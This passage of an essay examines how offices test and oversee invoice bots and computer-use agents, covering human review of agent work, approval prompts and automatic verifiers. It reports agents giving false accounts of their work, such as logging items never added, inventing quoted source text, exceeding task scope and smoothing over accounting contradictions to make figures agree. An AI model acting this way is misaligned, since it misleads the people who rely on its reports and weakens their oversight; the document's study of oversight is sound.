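Waddoups described a company that got into trouble with its external auditors because it didn't know how many bots it had. Eulerich and colleagues recommend keeping an inventory that records each bot's purpose, location, version and assigned responsibilities, and regularly comparing it with the bots that are actually running. If the inventory also lists the programs and files each bot uses, the owner can look up which bots to test again when the accounting system is due for an update.

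Those tests should follow every change to the bot or to a program it operates. The COSO paper also advises against letting the person who develops and tests a change release it into live use. A good set of test invoices has known answers and includes some that the bot should refuse, such as a duplicate, one with a blank total and one in the wrong currency. NYU Langone's staff also launched cautiously, running live reports ten at a time and checking each batch before starting the next, until they were satisfied.

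An exception queue is a list of items that the bot has set aside for a person, with the reason for each. It lets the bot continue with the rest of the work without guessing. Someone must have time to clear the queue, though, or suppliers will go unpaid and the office will be tempted to loosen the rules. A sudden drop in exceptions also deserves attention, because if the bot usually sets aside 20 invoices a night and then none for a week, the invoices may have improved, but a rule may also have stopped working. The queue contains only the problems that somebody anticipated, which is why NYU's three wrong updates never entered it.

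Monitoring an invoice bot's uptime means checking that it started at 2 a.m., processed 400 invoices and finished by 2.40. To monitor its results, staff compare the number and total value of invoices received with those posted, and check a few postings against the invoice PDFs each morning. Some companies use what EY calls "supervisory bots", which monitor other bots' critical tasks and raise an alarm when they detect a possible problem. A supervisory bot that reads only the first bot's log will miss a wrong amount if the log records the posting as successful.

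### What carries over to agents

All of these controls make sense for computer-use agents. The inventory may matter even more, because an employee can start an agent by typing a sentence, without writing a script or asking the IT department.

Agents differ from bots mainly in how they handle obstacles. A bot usually stops, or repeats the same fault on every item, while an agent improvises. Schulz and colleagues also built an AI agent to collect the breast-scan reports. They told it to try the first name alone if a search for the patient's full name failed, and to work around technical error messages instead of starting again. The agent found every patient registered with the laboratory. But in an accounts system with three suppliers called Anderson, a similar instruction could lead an agent to post an invoice to the wrong one, and the run would show no failure.

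The agent was also less predictable than the bot. Schulz and colleagues ran both on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, with no change to the website's layout in between. The bot missed no reports in either round, while the agent missed five of 71 in the first and none in the second. The published percentages imply that the agent also saved seven wrong documents in the first round and four in the second. It took 13 times as long as the bot and cost about six times as much per report.

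The study also lists a "complete download rate" of 100% for the agent, defined as the share of registered patients for whom it had collected every expected exam. That is hard to reconcile with five missing reports, and an office that monitored only this figure would have seen no sign of a problem.

The comparison favours the bot in two ways. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and now dated model, and the website never changed, so the comparison did not test the agent's ability to handle a new layout, which is the main reason to prefer an agent.

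In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, the older benchmark of short desktop tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%. On the other 42% or so of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single test could have shown either result. One successful test is much stronger evidence that a script will work again, as long as the screen and input stay the same.

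Unlike a script, a model can give different results on the same task even with the randomness in its choices switched off. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues switched it off in three smaller models, two became more consistent and one became less so, and all three still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in another. Purely cosmetic changes to the screen reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed three times out of three from 61% to 56%. Clearer instructions helped more. When the task descriptions spelled out what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent's share rose from 45% to 58%.

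Newer models score higher on short tasks, which leaves less room for variation. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks, and the model averaged 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points. But a steady average doesn't show that the same tasks succeeded every time. If each failure fell on a different task, nearly half the tasks could have failed once in the five runs.

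An office rarely repeats exactly the same task, however. One invoice differs from the next in supplier and amount. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested how consistently agents performed the same operation on different records in ServiceNow, a system companies use to handle internal requests and incidents. With GPT-5.4, an agent that used a web browser handled all the sampled records correctly in only 15% of task types. An agent that typed commands did so in 46%, although the two had similar overall success rates. Which approach was more consistent depended on the model, as typing commands was less consistent than using the browser with two Claude models.

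Testing an agent therefore takes more runs and more varied examples than testing a bot. An agent that gets nine invoices in ten right will pass a one-invoice test 90% of the time, but a ten-invoice test only 35% of the time (0.9^10) if its errors are independent. The office also has more reasons to retest, because a new version of the AI model or a reworded instruction can change the agent's behaviour even when every screen stays the same.

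An office can keep some of a script's predictability by giving the agent less to do. Schulz and colleagues left the date filter, the duplicate check and the download to ordinary code, which the agent had to call. NYU Langone uses a model to read each report and a bot to write the date, unless any of nine conditions stops it. An accounts department could divide the work in the same way, with an agent that reads the invoice and a script that posts it. The script would still post a misread £3,740, since that amount breaks no rule. But it would handle every invoice the same way, so the office could concentrate its repeated testing on how well the agent reads.

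## How many errors do people catch when they check an agent's work?

If an agent reads the invoices and a script posts them, somebody still has to check the agent's reading. A person can approve the agent's plan, approve single actions, follow the trace, or compare the finished work with its sources. Each check puts different evidence in front of the person. In the electricity case, where the agent misread £3,140 as £3,740, the evidence would be:

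| Check | What the person sees | Could it reveal the misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | "Read the bill, post it, add it to Friday's payments" | No, because the agent hasn't read the bill yet |
| Approving an action | "Pay £3,740 to the electricity supplier" | Only if the person looks up the bill |
| Following the trace | The agent's notes and screenshots, including one of the bill | Yes, if the person opens that screenshot and reads the digits afresh |
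| Inspecting the finished work | The ledger entry next to the PDF | Yes |

In experiments, people who set out to find errors usually caught between 50% and 70% of them. People clicking through approval prompts caught about one in seven.

### Approving plans and single actions

The best usage data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Until August 2026, it asked most users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives an approval rate of 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted in either post, so the difference may not be a trend.

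An accounts department may not have the same habits as programmers, but office users will soon see fewer approval prompts too. In October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would by default use an automated check instead of asking individuals and small teams to approve each action.

The 39% doesn't measure how often users found mistakes in plans, because rejecting a plan before work starts is also an easy way to ask for something different. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that many participants using a computer-use agent added their own preferences at the planning stage. It also cites an experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) in which involving users in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Checking a plan can stop an agent from opening last year's tax return if the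 plan names the year, but it can't catch errors that arise later.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

You can't tell from an approval rate alone whether people are reading the prompts. Suppose an agent asks permission 1,000 times and 20 of the requests should be refused, so a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. A careful reviewer refuses all 20, plus 10 harmless ones out of caution. A careless reviewer clicks "no" 30 times at random and usually catches at most one bad request. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the careful reviewer's detection rate is 100% and the careless reviewer's is about 3% on average.

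The rate also depends on which prompts people still see, because users who have turned off routine prompts see a different mix from those who haven't. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic arranged this with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor:

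1. Each tester worked with the agent on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what.
2. Partway through the session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

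We would expect this when errors are rare. After 50 harmless prompts, a person has learned that reading them changes nothing, and the 51st looks much like the others. But the figures don't prove that individual testers became less attentive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked fastest may have got through the most prompts. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. And Anthropic was testing its own product, in support of a decision to show fewer prompts.

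Still, 17% is low even for the start of a session, and these commands were visibly dangerous, unlike a plausible payment of £3,740. Anthropic concedes that someone who checks every action carefully may do better than the automated check.

### Reading the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research and one at the University of Washington, published three studies of how people read agent traces in February 2026. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

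In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. The result that person and agent reached together was wrong in:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes

(The totals differ because some attempts ran out of time or hit technical problems.)

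The agent's log misled the participant in the one failed pizza order. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant read and believed it, but the basket on the website held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

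These fractions are failure rates for the person and agent together, not detection rates, because some participants had no error to find and others found one they couldn't fix. The next two studies come closer to measuring detection, because the agent had already finished and participants only had to judge whether its answer was right.

The second study tried three ways of condensing the trace. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with phrases that linked to screenshots. The third, called a specification, was a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. The full trace was always available too.

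Going by the published percentages, participants judged wrong answers 69 times and were right 36 times, or 52%. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification. However, each design was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have had easier errors. Participants also took the longest with the specification.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps looked reasonable. Reasonable steps are weak evidence of a correct result, since they would look the same if the agent had used the wrong year's tax return. The flowchart, which drew the most attention to the process, had the lowest detection rate.

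### The redesigned display

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Two answers in each set of four were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

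| | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size here is Hedges' *g*. It expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread among individual values:

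*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>ordinary</sub>) / *s*

*M* is the average for each display, *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for a bias in small samples. Average confidence differs by 1.18 points between the displays, and the standard deviation is about 1.35. *J* is about 0.96, so *g* is roughly 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

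A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, so the new display may have made no difference to either. The saving of 41 seconds per detected error is therefore plausible but not established. Only the interval for participants' confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every missed error as a separate observation even though one participant could miss several.

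The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the redesign didn't improve error detection in this sample. Participants made two more correct judgements with the new display only because they rejected no right answers, whereas they had rejected two with the ordinary display. With only 24 wrong answers per display, though, the 54% detection rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain or loss.

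The rise in confidence matters because an office might use reviewers' doubts to decide what to check again. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident on average than people who accepted a right one (3.6 against 5.0). With the new display, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so lower confidence no longer indicated a wrong answer.

One likely cause is the green ticks. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick.

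All three studies used web tasks rather than bookkeeping, and a clerk who sees the same supplier's bill every month may catch more errors. But several participants said they wouldn't check as thoroughly in everyday work, especially when little was at stake.

### Automation bias

The participant who trusted the log over the basket may have shown *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when better evidence is available. One case isn't enough to tell, because the same person might have overlooked the missing item without any log. Testing for automation bias requires a comparison group that works without the automated system.

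*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes such an experiment, which Dennis Galletta and others ran in 2005. Some students wrote with a grammar checker and others without one. To the researchers' surprise, the students with the checker made more grammatical errors. They had often accepted wrong suggestions, and so put errors into sentences that had been correct.

Grammar checkers of that period raised many false alarms, so the size of the effect won't carry over to a modern agent. The bias could be stronger, though, because people have less reason to doubt a system that is nearly always right. An office can avoid some of this bias by hiding the agent's answer at first. A clerk who types the amount from the PDF before seeing the agent's £3,740 can't be swayed by it, and a program can then compare the two numbers.

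### Inspecting the finished work

Spreadsheet researchers have tested this kind of check for decades, usually by planting errors in a file and asking people to find them. Panko puts the average detection rate at 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in all.

People miss errors even in a very small file. In an experiment reported in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students looked for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and found about half. Those with a printed copy found more than those at a screen, but took longer. Seeing the formulas made no discernible difference, so access to the agent's formulas may not help a reviewer much either.

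Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* avoids this problem by using 97 errors that students had made by accident in an earlier exercise. Other students, each checking one spreadsheet, found 56% of the errors, which is close to the usual rate. They caught 69% of execution errors, where the spreadsheet's author had the right idea but mistyped something or selected the wrong cell, and 48% of errors where the idea itself was wrong.

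Experience seems to help, although the evidence is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave a workbook with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. A 1993 experiment found that experienced spreadsheet users were no better than novices at finding formula errors, but it relied on people's own descriptions of their experience.

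The professionals did worse than the students on one simple error. A formula tested whether expenses exceeded 7,000, but the instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals visited the cell twice, and those who fixed it spent about 26 seconds there in total. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic at a glance and didn't look closely at the number. A bookkeeper could miss the error in £3,740 for the same reason, since only one digit of the entry is unfamiliar.

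### What a second and third reviewer add

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students first searched a spreadsheet alone for eight planted errors, then met in groups of three to inspect it again. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The groups found no new errors when they met and only pooled those their members had already found. One group left out an error that a member had reported.

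If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, three people would together find 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37^3). The actual groups found fewer because their members tended to miss the same ones. For example, if each person has a 90% chance of finding each of the easy half of the errors and a 30% chance of finding each of the hard half, one person finds 60% on average. Three people find almost all the easy errors and 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall. That is very close to the measured result, and it fits Panko's finding that groups helped most with the errors that individuals found hardest.

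Two colleagues who check an agent's workbook should therefore work separately and compare lists afterwards, which doesn't require a long meeting. Even a large group of reviewers will miss an error that none of them is equipped to recognise.

### Which errors people miss

Panko considers omissions especially dangerous because people so rarely detect them. If someone forgets to include a cost in a budget, the spreadsheet has no wrong cell for an inspector to find.

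Not all the data agree. In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 experienced users searched a spreadsheet for 15 planted errors and found 37% on average. The error they found most often was an omitted variable, which 58% of them caught. Far fewer caught a number stored as text (15%), a faulty lookup formula (6%) or a date problem (2%).

The two findings may concern different kinds of omission. A reader who knows the calculation can see that a formula lacks a variable, but a missing row leaves nothing to read. Agents produce the second kind of omission when they drop an instruction or miss an item in a list. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same difficulty with traces. One participant could check particular facts but could not tell whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

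Whether a reviewer notices a missing item can depend on where the check starts. In the case of the agent that ordered nine award trophies instead of ten, a reviewer who looks up each ordered trophy in the source document will find nine matches and miss the error. Going through the award categories in the document and ticking off each one on the order will show that one category has no trophy.

### What people do after an agent fails

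A user who finds an error can also change how the agent works. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) studies what it calls delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in a way its user didn't expect. The researchers sorted reports from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, such as exceeding the task's scope or reporting actions the agent never took. They then showed each of 73 experienced users short scenarios covering five of these kinds and asked what the users had done or would do in response.

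One participant's agent changed more than it should have, so the participant listed every change, discarded them all and redid the fix by hand. The participant now reads the list of changes after each task instead of trusting the agent's summary. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term response was to rewrite the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures they described. People restricted the agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and checked its output by hand after it gave false reports.

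New instructions are quick to write and make sense when the agent misunderstood what the user wanted, but they are less effective against silent errors. Hu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to check the outcome of every step, and it still summarised a document it had never opened. None of the three main responses involves finding out who has already used the wrong result.

Participants rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). These are opinions about written scenarios, so they can't show how often people miss serious failures. But the study shows that memory is a poor record of failures. When asked at the start to recall a failure they had experienced, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After they read the scenarios, each of the 23 kinds was familiar to at least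 one participant from experience. An office that wants to know which errors its agents make should write them down as people find them.

People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again than those who had only imagined one. They may have learned to cope, but the result could also reflect who took part. Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users of agents, 45% of them software engineers, which left out anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure.

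### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the source itself. For the electricity bill, that means having the PDF open next to the ledger entry. The agent's summary of the PDF is not enough, and neither is a tick beside "amount verified".

People checking an agent's work should be asked specific questions. In Howe and Simkin's 2006 experiment, students were told beforehand that the spreadsheet might contain clerical errors such as misspellings, and they found 66% of them. Bishop and McDaid used nearly the same workbook without that hint, and their students corrected 11%. The two groups differed in other ways, and many people in the second thought spelling didn't matter, but the gap is very large. "Does the amount due on the PDF match the ledger?" is a better question than "Is this entry correct?" However, people may then check only what is easy to ask about. In the third trace study,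 participants often verified the arithmetic and missed an error elsewhere.

Reviewers also need enough time to inspect everything they are responsible for. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each person selected, and the share of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. More skilled inspectors may also be more thorough, so making a poor inspector check more cells might help less than this figure suggests. Still, reviewers have to inspect a cell to find an error in it. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 unique formulas. At that pace, 200 unique formulas would take seven and a half hours. Panko advises inspecting for no more than about two hours at a time and warns that detection falls as inspectors speed up, so the job would need four sittings. An agent can write such a workbook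 in minutes, so most offices will have to choose which parts to inspect fully.

Finally, reviewers need to be able to reject an agent's work. Participants in these experiments faced no consequences for rejecting an answer, so their detection rates measure how many errors people notice, not how many an office would stop. At work, a rejection can delay a supplier's payment or annoy the manager who is waiting for the forecast. Reviewers may also need more options than "approve" and "reject". Four participants in the first trace study wanted to give the agent a different instruction instead. A clerk who spots the £3,740 on Friday afternoon should be able to correct the amount or hold the payment without finding a manager first.

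## Which errors can automatic checks catch?

Inspecting one large workbook by hand can take a working day, but a program can compare a thousand ledger entries with their invoices in seconds. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as "these two totals must agree", while others use an AI model to assess the agent's work. Either kind is a *verifier* if it checks whether the work meets the task's requirements.

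### Fixed rules

Most of these checks are older than computers, and each has a blind spot.

| Check | How it works | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control total | Compare the sum of the invoices received with the sum posted | An invoice the agent skipped | An invoice posted to the wrong supplier |
| Three-way match | Compare the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received | A bill for 12 chairs when 10 arrived | A wrong price that the agent typed into both the order and the invoice record |
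| Bank reconciliation | Compare the ledger's payments with the bank's | A payment made once but entered twice in the ledger | A wrong amount that went from the ledger to the bank |
| Range check | Flag amounts outside set limits | £31,400 for a £3,140 bill | £3,740 for the same bill |
| Duplicate check | Flag a repeated supplier and invoice number | One invoice that arrived by email twice | The same invoice with a digit of its number misread |
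| Before-and-after comparison | List every difference between the old file and the new one | A deleted row on a sheet the agent had no reason to touch | A wrong number in the cell the agent had to fill |

Comparing two figures can catch an error only if the second figure doesn't depend on the same mistake. The bank's record of the £3,740 electricity payment came from the ledger, so it would match the ledger, but the supplier's own statement would not. A control total has the same weakness if the agent calculates it, because its sum of "invoices received" would include the misread amount.

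Sometimes a single document contains enough figures for a script to check whether the agent read them correctly. If an electricity bill shows £2,616.67 before tax, £523.33 in tax and £3,140.00 in total, the agent can record all three and the script can add the first two. If the agent misread the total, it won't match the sum. The check doesn't work if the agent reads only the total and calculates the other two figures from it.

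An office could also tighten the range check. If last month's bill was £3,050, a limit of 10% either way would flag £3,740, but it would also flag a correct bill in the first cold month of the year. Fixed rules cause false alarms too, and making a rule more sensitive usually causes more of them.

Comparing files before and after a task is the best of these rules for finding changes nobody requested. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a system that compares a database row by row before and after a run, then has an AI model decide whether the differences match the intended change "and nothing else". The verifiers in *AgentProofBench* (2026) are fixed programs that take the task and the states saved before and after the run, and they work without an AI model. For a workbook, the comparison has to cover formulas as well as displayed values, because an agent can replace a formula with its current result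 without changing the value displayed.

Rules written in advance can also reject good work. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two reviewers checked runs graded by OSWorld-Verified's test scripts. They found no mistakes among the runs the scripts had passed, but one counted 37 correct runs that the scripts had failed, and the other counted 35. One agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and a few other names. Another put a new column in position D, but the script checked only column C.

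Searching an agent's actions for dangerous words is a much weaker rule. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified 65 unsafe actions in software, terminal and science tasks. Most were destructive operations on files, data or databases. A keyword scan missed 77% of the 65.

### When the agent sees that the figures disagree

Telling an agent that its work failed a check and letting it fix the problem can go wrong, as an accounting benchmark shows. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents, and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 bundles, the documents contradicted each other. For example, a bank statement's closing balance might conflict with another record, or an invoice's total might be wrong. The correct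 response was to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank.

The models detected a problem in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%) and identified the right kind of contradiction in 994 (72%). They did best on simple banking conflicts and worst on tax rules that vary by region. A fixed rule should catch every mismatched closing balance, as long as a program can extract both figures, so there is little reason to use a model for that check.

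Arithmetic is another job for an ordinary program. When a ledger program added up the entries written by the model DeepSeek Chat, the resulting balance sheet was right 47% of the time, compared with 7% for the balance sheet the model reported itself.

Tumpati and colleagues then gave three models the ledger program's list of where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries, and one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But on the contradictory bundles, the same feedback lowered the share of contradictions that the models identified correctly. It fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 for Qwen 3 235B. Gemini 3 Flash lost 13 points, which could be chance. The feedback listed differences between figures, and the models tended to remove those differences instead of looking for problems in the documents.

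An agent that learns of a £600 gap between the ledger and a supplier's statement could post £600 to "sundry expenses" and report that the accounts agree. I would let an agent correct its own sums, but send differences between two outside records to a person.

The benchmark also shows that only requiring each entry to cite a document isn't enough. With Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries that had the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, so a reviewer who followed the citation would open a PDF that didn't support the number.

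### What an AI verifier examines

No fixed rule can decide whether an email fairly summarises a project document. An AI verifier can try to judge this, and the errors it can find depend on whether it examines the trace, the final state of the files and records, or both.

An automatic check that reads only the trace or only the final state can miss errors. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address but the program never saves the change. The last screenshot shows the new address, so a verifier that reads only the trace may accept the work. Reading the database would reveal the old address. But if the agent mistakenly took a wage from last year's tax return, the number in the form looks fine, and only the trace shows which return the agent opened.

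An agent's final reply is weaker evidence of success than its actions or the resulting records. In a test on customer records and similar business systems, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) found that judging four agents only by their final replies overstated their success rates by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, compared with also checking their actions and the records.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a verifier from Google and the University of Hong Kong that uses both kinds of evidence. After the agent stops, it works as follows:

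1. It looks round the machine to learn which programs, folders and databases are there.
2. It turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements.
3. For each requirement, it chooses a check, such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database.
4. Fixed rules then weigh the findings. The agent's own statement that it did something can't confirm a requirement, but a stored file or record can. Rejecting a requirement takes two separate findings.
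5. The verdict is success, failure or no decision.

The last option is useful in an office, because an undecided case can go to a person.

The Microsoft Research verifier described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) relies on the trace but selects its evidence more carefully than most. It writes its criteria before it reads the run, because otherwise the AI model tends to write criteria that suit whatever the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and searches separately for side effects, such as a warranty the user never asked for. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got the result they wanted. An agent that is stopped by a login page because it has no password can get full marks on the first score and fail the second.

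### Detection rates and false alarms

In *OSReward*, the broadest test of AI verifiers so far, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 AI models judge 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people had independently labelled each run as a success or failure, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. A harder subset of 284 runs consists mostly of those the three people had labelled differently.

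The table converts the published results into detection rates (the share of failed runs that the verifier rejected) and false alarm rates (the share of successful runs that it rejected). In the papers, "false positive" often means a failed run that the verifier accepted, which is the opposite error from a false alarm.

| Verifier | Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSReward, all runs | 88.9% | 8.9% |
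| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSReward, hard subset | 69.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | OSReward, hard subset | 17.2% | 9.3% |
| WebJudge, an earlier verifier | 106 web runs (Rosset and colleagues) | 60% | 12% |
| Microsoft's verifier | The same 106 web runs | 92% | 31% |
| Single-pass AI judge | OSWorld | 72.1% | 25.0% |
| VeriCUA | OSWorld | 86.1% | 28.7% |
| VeriCUA | AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks | 92.3% | 12.1% |

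The better verifiers catch most failures, but several also reject more than a quarter of the good work. Microsoft's verifier caught 99% of failures on a separate set of 140 runs, with a 32% false alarm rate, but its designers had used those runs to refine it, so the 92% is a fairer estimate. VeriCUA's false alarms include runs it left undecided, which the researchers counted as rejections. It decided 78% of the OSWorld runs and was right on 88.7% of those. Its true accuracy could be somewhat higher, because its verdicts were judged against OSWorld's own test scripts, and similar scripts sometimes fail good work.

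Most models more often make the opposite mistake of accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two thirds of all errors in Sun, Cheng and colleagues' study. The models relied heavily on what the agent had written. Removing the agent's comments and actions from the trace changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the models received changed only 5% to 7%. A confident false report is therefore likely to fool an AI verifier as well as a person.

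The misread electricity bill would be difficult to catch. The models had more trouble catching failures that depend on reading the screen than faults in planning. They also received only the last five screenshots by default, and the agent might have closed the bill long before those were taken. A verifier that opens the PDF itself has a much better chance of catching the error.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that omissions are also hard to catch, because a run with a missing step still looks like ordinary text and ordinary tool use. It cites a study by Advani that tried five AI judges with five sets of instructions on false reports of success. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one.

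Even when an automatic check correctly marks a run as failed, the reviewer may still have a lot of work to do to find the mistake. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best found it in 32.3% of failed terminal runs and 26.8% of failed software runs. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed runs they studied in those two fields, so working backwards from the end wouldn't help the reviewer much.

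*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a much better result than the rest. People re-scored runs without knowing the AI judge's verdicts. Of 480 runs the judge had accepted, 475 were complete successes and five were partial successes. Of 480 it had rejected, 25 were complete successes. These figures measure how often the judge's verdicts were right, not what share of failures it caught, and they come from the 16 applications the system was built around. An AI judge can also do badly on a task that looks simpler. For example, one tracked DELEGATE-52's measurements of document damage poorly. An office needs to test a verifier on its own kind of work before relying on these rates.

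### Right answers from wrong calculations

A verifier that checks only the final answer can pass a faulty calculation. Suppose a manager asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. The agent forgets to exclude them, but the northern region comes first either way, so the answer passes. Next quarter the north has many trial accounts, and the same query returns the wrong region.

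Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, tried to measure how often this happens. They use "trace integrity" to mean that the recorded calculation does what the user asked, someone else can rerun it, and the reported answer follows from it. They gave 100 database questions to Claude Haiku 4.5 under three sets of instructions. A program compared each answer with the known one, and compared each query's structure with that of a correct query to find faults such as a missing filter or an average replaced by a sum.

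| Instructions | Correct answers | Correct answers whose trace failed | Traces that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query directly | 20 | 11 (55%) | 39 |
| Summarise the steps first | 22 | 13 (59%) | 43 |
| Write a structured plan first | 24 | 11 (46%) | 40 |

About half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the check. The samples are tiny, and the 55% has a 95% confidence interval of 31.5% to 76.9%, so the study can't show which instructions are best. The study also overstates the problem somewhat, because the program sometimes rejected valid queries written in an unusual way.

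The last column shows that, with direct instructions, only nine of the 39 traces that passed belonged to correct answers. The other 30 had an acceptable structure but a wrong answer, though some of those questions may have had more than one defensible reading. An office that checked only the traces would have approved all 30, so it needs to check the answer and the calculation separately.

### Checking which tools the agent used

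A simpler check is whether the agent opened the source at all. Ye and Lin, two engineers at the chipmaker Infineon, report in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) that they needed this check after testing agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. One model gave the right values without opening any datasheets, and invented the source text it quoted. A setting meant to keep its answers in a fixed format had silently stopped it from using its tools. The accuracy test passed the answers because they matched the datasheets. A person found the problem by reading the log.

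They then wrote two rules that use only the log of tool calls, not the answer. One flags runs where the agent never opened any part of the datasheet. The other flags runs where it opened the datasheet but never used the search or table tools, which it would need for a second look.

To test the rules, Ye and Lin planted 50 faults by taking those tools away from the agent, and the rules found all 50. The perfect score follows from the design, since an agent without a search tool can't search, and the rule checks for a missing search. The experiment shows that the logging works, but it gives little indication of how many natural errors the rules would find.

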